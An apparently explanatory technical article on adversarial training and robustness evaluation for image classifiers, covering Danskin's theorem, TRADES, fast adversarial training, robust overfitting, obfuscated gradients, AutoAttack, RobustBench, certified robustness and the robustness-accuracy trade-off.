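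The MNIST network was small enough to inspect. Its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight, so the layer acted as a set of brightness thresholds. If a pixel is darker than a threshold by more than the radius, no allowed change can push it over. Thresholding works well for ink on blank paper but probably wouldn't for photographs. Mądry and colleagues then tried to build such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and a simple PGD attack fooled the resulting network on every test image.

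### Danskin's theorem and its correction

Step 6 of the loop treats the changed image as fixed. But the worst change depends on the parameters, so an update to the parameters also moves the worst change. Danskin's theorem, which dates from the 1960s, says when the trainer can ignore this. Let φ(θ) be the worst-case loss on one example, which is the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S. The theorem requires S to be closed and bounded, and the gradient of the loss with respect to θ to vary continuously with both θ and δ. If exactly one change δ* attains the maximum, then

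$$\nabla\varphi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x+\delta^*,\,y).$$

In words, the gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient at the worst change. If several changes tie for the maximum, φ can have a kink at θ. It then has no single gradient, only a slope in each direction h:

$$\varphi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta^*}\; h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x+\delta^*,\,y).$$

When several perturbations tie for the highest loss, a small parameter step in direction h is sure to lower the worst-case loss only if it lowers the loss at every one of them.

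Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023) that a step against the gradient at only one of the tied changes can raise the worst-case loss. This contradicts a stronger conclusion that Mądry and colleagues drew from the theorem, that such a step always lowers it. Suppose that changes A and B tie, both with a loss of 1, and that the gradient with respect to two parameters is (1, 1) at A and (−2, 1) at B. A trainer whose search finds only A moves the parameters in the direction (−1, −1). The loss at A changes at a rate of −1 − 1 = −2, but the loss at B changes at a rate of 2 − 1 = +1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the losses become 0.8 and 1.1, so the worst-case loss rises from 1 to 1.1. A smaller learning rate shrinks the rise but doesn't remove it. A step against (0, 1) with the same learning rate of 0.1 would have lowered both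 losses to 0.9.

The original proof showed that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient, and inferred that it falls in the opposite direction. That inference is valid where the loss is smooth, but not at a kink. Cevher, who helped correct the proof, gives a simple counterexample in the lecture *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. The maximum of θδ over δ between −1 and 1 is |θ|, which rises in both directions from θ = 0.

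The better direction in the example, (0, 1), is a mixture of two thirds of A's gradient and one third of B's. Latorre and colleagues propose a method called Danskin's Descent Direction, which takes a finite set of adversarial examples and looks for the best weighted combination of their gradients, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains.

The experiment with 100,000 restarts found many separate peaks of almost equal height, and Cevher reports the same pattern. This makes the inner search look manageable, but it also suggests that near-ties are common, even if exact ties are rare.

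Even so, the flaw seems to do limited harm in practice. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues' method raised robustness faster than PGD early in training, on networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (layers that rescale activations using the statistics of the current batch). On more usual networks, with batch normalisation and ReLU units (which output zero for any negative input), plain PGD training still did better. They write that current theory cannot explain this.

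One possible reason is that the step after the next search often makes up for the harm done by the previous one. In the example, the step against A's gradient leaves B as the worst change. If the next search finds B, an equal step against B's gradient, (−2, 1), brings the losses to 0.9 at A and 0.6 at B. The two steps together lower the worst-case loss from 1 to 0.9, even though each used only one change.

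Deep networks break two more of the theorem's assumptions. ReLU units make the loss non-smooth in the parameters, though Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on a non-smooth point. PGD also finds local maxima, while the theorem requires the global maximum. They argue that a local maximum is the global maximum over some smaller set around it, so the update still makes the network more robust to that particular perturbation. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), however, points out that even the version of the theorem for non-smooth functions needs a truly optimal perturbation, and that at a suboptimal one the gradient can be zero, which leaves training stuck. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but notes that in practice the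 networks do become robust, at least to the type of perturbation they were trained on.

### The TRADES loss

Training only on changed images lowers clean accuracy. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, is the most common alternative to the plain objective. It splits the loss into a part for being right on the unchanged image and a part for giving the same answer on the changed one:

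$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\,\max_{\delta\in S}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for x. The KL divergence between two such lists p and q is the sum over classes of p·ln(p/q), which is zero when the lists are identical and grows as they differ more. If the network gives a dog photograph probabilities of 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat", and a change to the photograph shifts them to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.9·ln(1.5) + 0.1·ln(0.25) = 0.23. With β = 6, this adds 1.36 to a clean loss of 0.11, even though the network still classifies the photograph as "dog".

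*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) places TRADES in a family with the older objectives. Each objective is the loss on the original image plus β times a second term. If that term is the loss on the changed image minus the loss on the original, β = 0 gives standard training, β = 1/2 gives the equal weighting that Goodfellow and colleagues used, and β = 1 gives the min-max objective. Replacing the difference with the KL divergence gives TRADES.

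The KL term does not use the label, so it penalises any change in the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct. It therefore expresses the intended invariance more directly than the min-max loss does, which suits a designer who uses the perturbation set as a prior on features. Unlabelled images can also contribute to training.

### The cost of the search and the one-step shortcut

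Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, and the parameter update requires one more of each. With seven steps, a batch therefore takes about eight times as much computation as in standard training. Engstrom and colleagues trained for 110 epochs, about as much computation as 880 standard epochs.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revisited the single-step attack, which many researchers had dismissed as too weak to train against. They added a random start to the attack and sped up training with lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and falls once. They also tested "free" adversarial training, a method by Shafahi and colleagues that repeats each batch several times and uses each backward pass to update both the perturbation and the parameters. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 8/255,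 with the speed-ups applied to every method and robustness tested using PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from zero | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| One step of 8/255, random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| One step of 10/255, random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| One step of 16/255, random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
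| "Free", eight repeats | 78.4% | 46.2% | 20.9 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues describe one-step training as just as effective as PGD. That is true when it is compared with the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues reported for PGD. But with the same speed-ups, seven-step PGD scored 4.6 points higher than the best one-step run and took less than six times as much computing time. The general speed-ups may matter more than the single step. The original PGD training took about 83 hours, although on a different network.

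The two rows with 0.0% show the main danger of the one-step method, which is that robust accuracy can suddenly drop to zero in the middle of training. Wong and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting. Clean accuracy does not reveal the collapse, and in the table it is highest for one of the collapsed networks. Mądry and colleagues had already seen this failure. Their wide CIFAR-10 network, trained on one-step attacks, correctly classified 95.1% of images attacked in one step, 90.3% of unchanged images and 0.0% of images attacked with PGD. A network that does better on attacked images than on clean ones has learned to exploit the attack. The loss has become so curved around each image that the gradient at the starting point no longer leads to harmful changes, although many exist nearby.

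The remedy is to periodically run a multi-step attack on a batch of training images and stop training if accuracy under that attack collapses. With early stopping, Wong and colleagues got 38.9% robust accuracy when the training attack started from zero perturbation and 40.4% when it used a step size of 16/255.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that a random start helps because it shortens the final perturbation, and a linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. This is simpler than the original explanation, that random starts make the attacks more varied. The results in the table fit it well, since only the two settings that produce full-length perturbations collapsed. These were a step of 8/255 from a zero start, which moves every value to the edge of the ball, and a step of 16/255 from a random start, which always reaches the edge after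 clipping. With a random start and clipping, a step of 8/255 gives a perturbation with about 82% of the full l2 length, and a step of 10/255 gives about 89%.

A shorter perturbation postpones the collapse without preventing it. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start moved the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. At a radius of 16/255, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* measured 22.2% robust accuracy for one-step training and 30.7% for ten-step PGD. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) used no random start but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the collapse began. That network kept recovering and ended up robust, while the version with random starts failed permanently after about 15,000 batches. One-step training with such a safeguard is good enough for trying out perturbation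 sets and radii. For a network whose features will be studied or reused, the extra computation of several steps seems worthwhile.

Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues (2019), in *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning*, save computation differently, by carrying a perturbation for each training image from one epoch to the next and improving it alongside the parameters. This way, they never have to complete a search for the worst perturbation. They prove that the method converges if the loss is convex in the parameters and strictly concave in the perturbation, but the loss of a deep network doesn't meet these conditions.

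### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Standard networks can usually train for as long as the budget allows without getting worse on new images. Robust networks can't. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and followed robust accuracy on the test set. It peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (a robust error of 43.2%), then slid to 48.6% by the end. Meanwhile, the worst-case loss on the training images kept falling. The same happened on every dataset and with both norms they tried:

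| Dataset and set | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |
| ImageNet, l2 76/255 | 37.0% | 5.2% |

Robust overfitting is gradual and starts after the learning rate drops. The network gets worse at resisting PGD on new images while it gets better at resisting PGD on the training images. In catastrophic overfitting, PGD succeeds on the training images too, so measuring PGD accuracy on both a training batch and a held-out batch is enough to distinguish the two failures.

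Rice and colleagues recommend early stopping: keeping the version of the network that did best on held-out images. With early stopping, plain PGD training did as well as TRADES, whose reported robust accuracy of 56.6% had been widely seen as a clear advance over PGD. TRADES also depended on early stopping. In a rerun, it reached 55.9% at its best but only 49.4% at the end of training. These best values are somewhat optimistic because Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point on the test set, whereas a fair estimate needs a separate validation set. They also tried smoother learning-rate schedules, penalties on the weights and two common ways of altering training images, but none of these, used alone, beat early stopping.

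Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, blame the objective. The trainer minimises cross-entropy to reduce errors, which is reasonable because cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error. The attacker maximises cross-entropy to cause errors, but maximising an upper bound does not guarantee an error. Suppose one change to the input gives the correct class a probability of 0.35 and two wrong classes 0.33 and 0.32, while another gives the correct class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.55. The cross-entropy is 1.05 for the first change and 0.80 for the second, so PGD favours the first, although only the second causes an error.

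Their alternative runs a separate search for each wrong class, maximises that class's score minus the correct class's score, and trains on the most successful result. Robust overfitting disappears in Cevher's learning curves for this method. But the method needs nine searches per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet.

### Synthetic data and recent methods

Robust overfitting suggests that the training sets are too small for the task, and Rice and colleagues found that additional unlabelled images were the only remedy that improved on early stopping. The most effective source of additional images so far is a diffusion model, a network that learns to generate images by removing noise step by step. Zekai Wang and colleagues made this a standard recipe in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023). They train the diffusion model on the same dataset as the classifier,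 so the method needs no new photographs.

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, list results for CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 8/255. They measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that is harder to beat than plain PGD. The networks are WideResNets, whose names give the depth first and then the width.

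| Synthetic images | Network | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34-10 | 200 | 84.6% | 55.3% |
| 1 million | 28-10 | 400 | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| 1 million | 28-10 | 800 | 91.4% | 64.0% |
| 20 million | 28-10 | 2,400 | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| 50 million | 70-16 | 2,000 | 93.3% | 70.7% |

The first million images raised robust accuracy by eight points, on a slightly smaller network. Doubling the epochs on the same images added only 0.6 points, so longer training alone probably doesn't explain the rise to 67.3%. The last row also uses a much larger network, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the network and how much from the additional images. These runs also need a lot of compute, because each uses ten PGD steps per batch for hundreds or thousands of epochs.

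Generated images help even when the generator has seen only the 50,000 photographs that the classifier also gets, which is a little surprising. Huang and colleagues doubt that better image quality, the usual explanation, is the main one. They point to earlier evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones. They also found that a network trained with synthetic data needs 11 directions of its representation to keep 99% of its clean accuracy, compared with 14 without such data.

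Their own method uses the diffusion model's internal activations as well as its images. During adversarial training, an extra loss term encourages the classifier's representation of an attacked image to resemble the diffusion model's representation of the original, with a small trainable network mapping between the two. The diffusion model stays fixed. Without synthetic data, this raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.6% to 89.2% and robust accuracy from 55.3% to 57.7%. When training already included 50 million synthetic images and the classifier was a vision transformer, robust accuracy rose from 71.3% to 72.0%.

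The additional term is a second prior on features and acts directly on the representation. Its benefit was largest for changes outside the set used in training. The ImageNet networks were trained against an l-infinity ball of radius 4/255. For one of them, a vision transformer, the term raised robust accuracy by 0.7 points within that ball and by 5.1 points against l2 changes of radius 2. The benefit seems to depend on what the diffusion model has learned, not just on its exposure to noise. When Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a similar network trained to classify noisy images, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below that of the recipe without any such term.

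*Generalist++* handles conflicts between goals by training separate copies of a network. One copy learns from unchanged images, another from l-infinity attacks and a third from l2 attacks, each with its own optimiser and settings. The algorithm keeps a running average of their parameters and, after a certain point in training, periodically resets every copy to that average. The final network is no larger than an ordinary one, but training updates two or three copies at every step. Wang and colleagues report a better balance between clean accuracy and robustness to both norms than methods that train one network on all of these inputs. A designer could use the same scheme for a perturbation set with several kinds of change, training one copy on each kind.

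## Measuring the robustness gained and the accuracy lost

Robust accuracy is the share of test examples that a network classifies correctly under every change in the perturbation set. For norm balls, computing it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, as Croce and colleagues note. Evaluators instead run an attack, which searches the set for a change that the network misclassifies, and count the images on which it fails. The resulting figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better search might have succeeded on some of those images. The robust accuracies that Mądry, Wong, Rice and their colleagues reported are all upper bounds of this kind.

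### Obfuscated gradients

Attacks often fail because the gradient gives them no useful direction. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways a defence can cause this. It may include a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. It may alter the input at random, so that each gradient applies to only one random draw. Or it may run a long loop before classifying, for instance to clean up the image, and the gradient can vanish or explode during backpropagation through that loop.

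None of these makes the network hard to fool. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth. The gradient of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so PGD doesn't move, yet raising a pixel from 0.54 to 0.56 changes the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6. Athalye and colleagues get around this by running the real defence forwards and using a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. Against random defences, they average the gradient over many draws.

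Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference whose designers claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Attacks adapted to these seven broke six completely and one partially, without exceeding the perturbation radius claimed for each defence. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 0.031.

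Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack, which suggests that the longer search is getting stuck.
- An attack that cannot see the network's gradients (a black-box attack) beats one that can (a white-box attack).
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images, although it could replace the whole image.
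- Random sampling inside the ball finds errors that the gradient attack misses.
- A much larger radius does not make the attack more successful.

A network can pass all five checks and still have misleading gradients because of the scale of its outputs. If the score for the correct class exceeds all the others by 100, its probability is so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1, and the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a CIFAR-10 network in which nearly every gradient entry had vanished in this way. Dividing all its scores by a constant, which changes none of its predictions, made PGD work much better.

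### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that evaluators would not have to tune an attack for each new defence. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the previous ones, and all settings are fixed:

1. A version of PGD takes 100 steps to raise the cross-entropy. The step size starts at twice the radius and halves whenever progress stalls, after which the search resumes from the best point so far.
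2. The same search uses a different loss and aims at each of nine wrong classes in turn.
3. An attack called FAB looks for the smallest change that produces an error, again with nine target classes.
4. Square Attack tries up to 5,000 random changes and uses only the network's output scores, without any gradient.

The loss in the second attack is there to deal with the scaling problem. In its basic form, it is

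$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 8 and 4, the loss is −2/6, or −0.33. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves it at −0.33, so a network cannot make the gradient vanish by inflating its scores.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks that have no random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one network, and more than ten points lower for 13 of them. The original evaluation of the exception had used a PGD attack with 180 restarts. One network kept 89.48% accuracy under the first of AutoAttack's component attacks and 0% under the second, so testing with a single attack can greatly overstate robustness.

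Networks trained with PGD mostly lost a few points of robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04% at l-infinity radius 8/255, and Wong and colleagues' one-step network fell from 46.06% to 43.21%. Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet network, trained with an l2 radius of 3, fell from 35.09% to 28.3%.

AutoAttack is still in common use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes this to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and diverse attacks. Croce and Hein themselves recommend it only as a minimum test.

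### What RobustBench fixes and excludes

The RobustBench leaderboard fixes the dataset, norm and radius, and its organisers run AutoAttack on submitted networks themselves. Each entry lists the network's architecture, whether training used extra data, clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack, and the lowest robust accuracy found with any attack.

The leaderboard's rules exclude networks that have generally zero input gradients, make random choices while classifying, or solve an optimisation problem for each input. These properties correspond closely to the causes of obfuscated gradients. Some excluded defences may well work, but Croce and colleagues know of no standard attack that tests them reliably. They accept that the exclusions could bias the leaderboard and say they will lift them if such an attack appears.

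AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness within the rules. It prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient attacks reached, since a black-box attack should not be the stronger one. This happened with a network whose reported robust accuracy was 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered that to 18.5%, and running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one lowered it to 7.4%.

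Some entries on RobustBench have lower robust accuracy under an adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular defence, than under AutoAttack. MeanSparse suppresses small variations around the mean in the activations of an already adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10 at l-infinity radius 8/255, its robust accuracy was 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% under an adaptive attack. Another defence added a neural ODE, a component that computes its output by solving a differential equation, to an existing robust network. Its robust accuracy was 71.28% until evaluators tested it on adversarial examples made for the original network, which reduced it to 64.20%. The original network's robust accuracy is 66.56%, so the addition had apparently made the gradients harder for attacks to follow without making the network more robust.

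### Certified robustness

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in the allowed set changes the model's prediction for a given input. The share of test images with both a certificate and a correct prediction is a lower bound on robust accuracy, so the true value lies between this share and the accuracy measured under attack.

Randomised smoothing gives such a guarantee for l2 balls. Instead of classifying the image once, it classifies many copies with random Gaussian noise added and returns the most common answer. Let σ (sigma) be the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value, and p the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class, with p above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the majority answer cannot change within the l2 radius

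$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is 0.64, which is larger than the l2 radius of 0.5 that RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10.

The formula comes from the worst possible classifier with the same p. Its boundary is flat and at right angles to the change, so only the noise component in that direction determines whether a noisy copy crosses it. If 90% of noisy copies stay on the correct side, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations away, a distance of 0.64. A change of that length moves the image onto the boundary, where the vote is tied. No other classifier with the same p loses its majority at a shorter distance.

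The evaluator doesn't know p exactly and has to estimate it from samples. Even if the network assigns the same class to 100,000 noisy copies, the evaluator can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Certifying a radius of 3 on ImageNet would therefore require a σ of at least 0.79, more than three quarters of the range from black to white. Few photographs remain recognisable under that much noise. The certificate also covers only the majority vote, not the underlying network used alone.

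Other methods compute provable bounds on a network's outputs directly. For one CIFAR-10 network trained for certification, RobustBench lists a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% at l-infinity radius 8/255, compared with 32.64% under AutoAttack. The network's true robust accuracy is therefore known to within 0.4 points, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. Training for certification works much better on MNIST's simple digits. Of the nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein attacked at radius 0.3, the most robust was one trained for certification, with a robust accuracy of 93.96% measured under attack and 93.32% proved. For networks not trained for certification, the proved figure is often far below the measured one.

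### Scores in late 2026

The table gives the highest robust accuracies on RobustBench. The second and fourth rows are AutoAttack results as listed by Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*.

| Dataset and set | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

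The networks in the second and fourth rows both use MeanSparse. Adaptive attacks lowered MeanSparse's scores by two to three points in the two l-infinity CIFAR rankings, so the figures for these two networks are probably somewhat too high as well.

The leaderboard is also out of date. Its newest entry is from 2024, and it lacks at least one much better ImageNet result. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes a very large vision transformer, trained on a web-scale image collection, that beat the previous l-infinity record by 11.4 points. If that record was the 59.56% that topped the leaderboard before MeanSparse, the new network reached about 71%. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues reported 72.0% in 2026, which is still below the top entry.

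Fast adversarial training has also improved. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that a small CIFAR-10 network trained this way reaches 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack at l-infinity radius 8/255, seven points more than Wong and colleagues' one-step network. The underlying method collapsed in about half of its runs, but none of four runs with an added safeguard collapsed.

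### A result without adversarial training

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report 86.81% clean accuracy and 76.63% robust accuracy at l-infinity radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10 for a network trained without adversarial examples. Its units are oscillators, each with a direction on a circle, and every update pulls neighbouring oscillators towards a common pattern. The network first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another, and then learns the labels with ordinary training.

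The oscillators start in random states, so RobustBench's rules exclude the network. Habibi and colleagues tested it with a version of AutoAttack for random defences, which averages each gradient over 20 draws. They also ran several checks for obfuscated gradients. Accuracy under PGD fell steadily from 79.80% with 10 steps to 76.10% with 100. Accuracy under Square Attack, a black-box attack, was 81.81%, so the gradient attacks were stronger, as expected.

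In another of their checks, however, adversarial examples made for an ordinary ResNet-50 reduced accuracy to 70.59%, six points below the AutoAttack figure, although the attack used no information about the oscillator network. Athalye and colleagues list this kind of result as a warning sign. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the figure further.

Adding the predictive stage to the same kind of oscillator network raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 11.65 points, from 64.98% to 76.63%, but raised accuracy on the transferred examples by only 3.5 points, from 67.05% to 70.59%. Part of the gain under AutoAttack may therefore come from gradients that are harder for the attack to use. Even so, 70% would be remarkable without adversarial training, since a standard ResNet-50 scored 0.31% under the same version of AutoAttack. The 76.63% should not be ranked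 against the leaderboard's 73.71% until someone has attacked the network more thoroughly.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Robust networks are usually less accurate on unchanged images than standard networks are. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed an artificial dataset in which this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d further features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

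With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, any single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of the weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign gives the correct label 99.9% of the time. An l-infinity adversary with radius 0.06 can shift every weak feature by that amount towards the wrong class. The average then has mean −0.03y, and its sign gives the correct label only 0.1% of the time. The same attack hardly changes the reliable feature, which is +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses it alone is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

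No classifier can have both advantages. Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of unchanged examples. In 5% of examples, the reliable feature has the wrong sign while the weak ones point to the correct class. The classifier errs on at most 1% of all examples, so it must follow the weak features in at least four fifths of these conflicts. The adversary makes the weak features look exactly as they would in the other class. This creates the same conflict in the 95% of examples where the reliable feature is correct, and the classifier again follows the weak features at least four fifths of the time, now wrongly. In the other 5%, all the features point to the wrong class. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. In general, if the reliable feature is correct with probability p and the clean error is at most δ, the limit is δp/(1 − p). More training data doesn't help, because the limit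 comes from the data distribution.

Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 that real image classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. They had proved that such a classifier exists when classes are at least twice the perturbation radius apart, and had measured larger distances than this between real images of different classes. They blamed the loss of accuracy on training methods, which either let the network's output change too quickly around each image or generalise poorly to new images.

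The measured distances are weaker evidence than they appear, because the artificial dataset would pass the same test even though the theorem doesn't apply to it. Two of its examples from opposite classes typically differ by more than 5 in at least one of the 10,000 weak features, while twice the radius is only 0.12. But the theorem requires separation between all inputs that could occur, and in this dataset every combination of feature values can occur in both classes. A finite sample of photographs can't show whether all possible photographs meet that requirement. Tsipras and colleagues prove only that robustness and accuracy can conflict. Clean accuracy falls in their experiments with real images, but the training method could equally be the cause.

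Papers rarely report a standard network's accuracy alongside a robust one's, so until recently it was hard to tell how much accuracy robust networks lose. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 RobustBench networks with published results for standard ones. The last column of the table includes only the robust networks for which he found a standard result with exactly the same architecture.

| Dataset and set | Robust networks | Mean gap to best standard network | Mean gap to same architecture |
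|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 points | −7.9 points (41 networks) |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 points | −4.0 points (9 networks) |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 points | −14.0 points (10 networks) |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 points | −8.5 points (30 networks) |

The last column is the better measure of the accuracy lost to robust training, since the best standard networks are often larger and some had far more training data. It is still imperfect because Bunzel took the standard results from papers and public collections, so the two networks in a pair may differ in training recipe as well as robustness.

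The averages include many old networks, and the loss of clean accuracy can now be much smaller. RobustBench lists a standard WideResNet-28-10 with 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and no robustness. With adversarial training at l-infinity radius 8/255 and 20 million synthetic images, the same architecture reaches 92.44% clean accuracy, a loss of 2.3 points. Bunzel's reference value for this architecture is 96.0%, which would make the loss 3.6 points.

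This improvement favours Yang and colleagues' view, because a fixed conflict in the data would not shrink with better training. But the standard network wasn't trained on the synthetic images, which might have raised its accuracy too. More data can also favour standard training. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were very few training images, especially on MNIST, and that standard networks became more accurate than adversarially trained ones only as the training set grew. A fairer test would be to train both kinds of network on the same very large dataset and see whether the accuracy gap closes.

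The loss in accuracy also depends on the kind of robustness required. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 229 networks on seven datasets and measured how often their predictions withstood random and worst-case changes to the input. Adversarial training improved both kinds of robustness, and usually protected against random changes better than methods designed for that purpose. Those methods kept more clean accuracy but gave less protection against worst-case changes.

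For a designer who wants to influence which features a network learns, some loss of accuracy may be acceptable or even a sign of success. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that standard networks may outperform people on some tasks by relying on brittle patterns that people ignore. A network that stopped using those patterns would lose the accuracy they provided.

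## How robust training changes which features a network learns

Tsipras and colleagues proved that when some predictive patterns are brittle, a classifier may have to give up accuracy to gain robustness, but their dataset was artificial. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues looked for such patterns in real photographs. They built training sets in which either mostly robust or mostly brittle patterns predict the label, and trained ordinary networks on them.

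### Useful, robust and non-robust features

For a task with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1, Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. They shift and scale it so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is useful if it is correlated with the label, so that for some positive ρ (rho)

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big]\ \ge\ \rho .$$

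It is robustly useful if some correlation remains after the adversary has made the worst allowed change to each input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in S}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma>0 .$$

A useful, non-robust feature is positively correlated with the label on unperturbed inputs, but under attack its average correlation turns negative, so it points to the wrong class.

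Suppose each input consists of two measurements. The first has mean y and variance 1, and the second has mean 0.1y and variance 0.01. Both means lie one standard deviation from zero, so the sign of either measurement alone gives the correct label 84% of the time. After scaling to unit variance, both have a usefulness of 0.71. An l2 adversary with radius 0.2 can lower the first mean from 1 to 0.8, which reduces its usefulness to 0.57. It can also move the second mean from 0.1 to −0.1, which reduces its usefulness to −0.71. But at radius 0.05 the second measurement would still be robustly useful, so whether a feature is robustly useful depends on the perturbation set as well as the data.

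*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows how much usefulness a linear feature loses under attack. If f(x) = a·x/s, where s is the standard deviation of a·x, an l2 adversary of radius ε lowers the feature's usefulness by ε‖a‖₂/s. Directions in which the data vary little therefore lose the most. When Goh plotted feature directions for CIFAR-10 trucks and frogs, the fine-grained patterns were less useful and less robust than the coarse ones, and no single pattern was clearly useful and non-robust. Adding up many weak patterns did produce a useful, non-robust feature, much like the average of weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' dataset.

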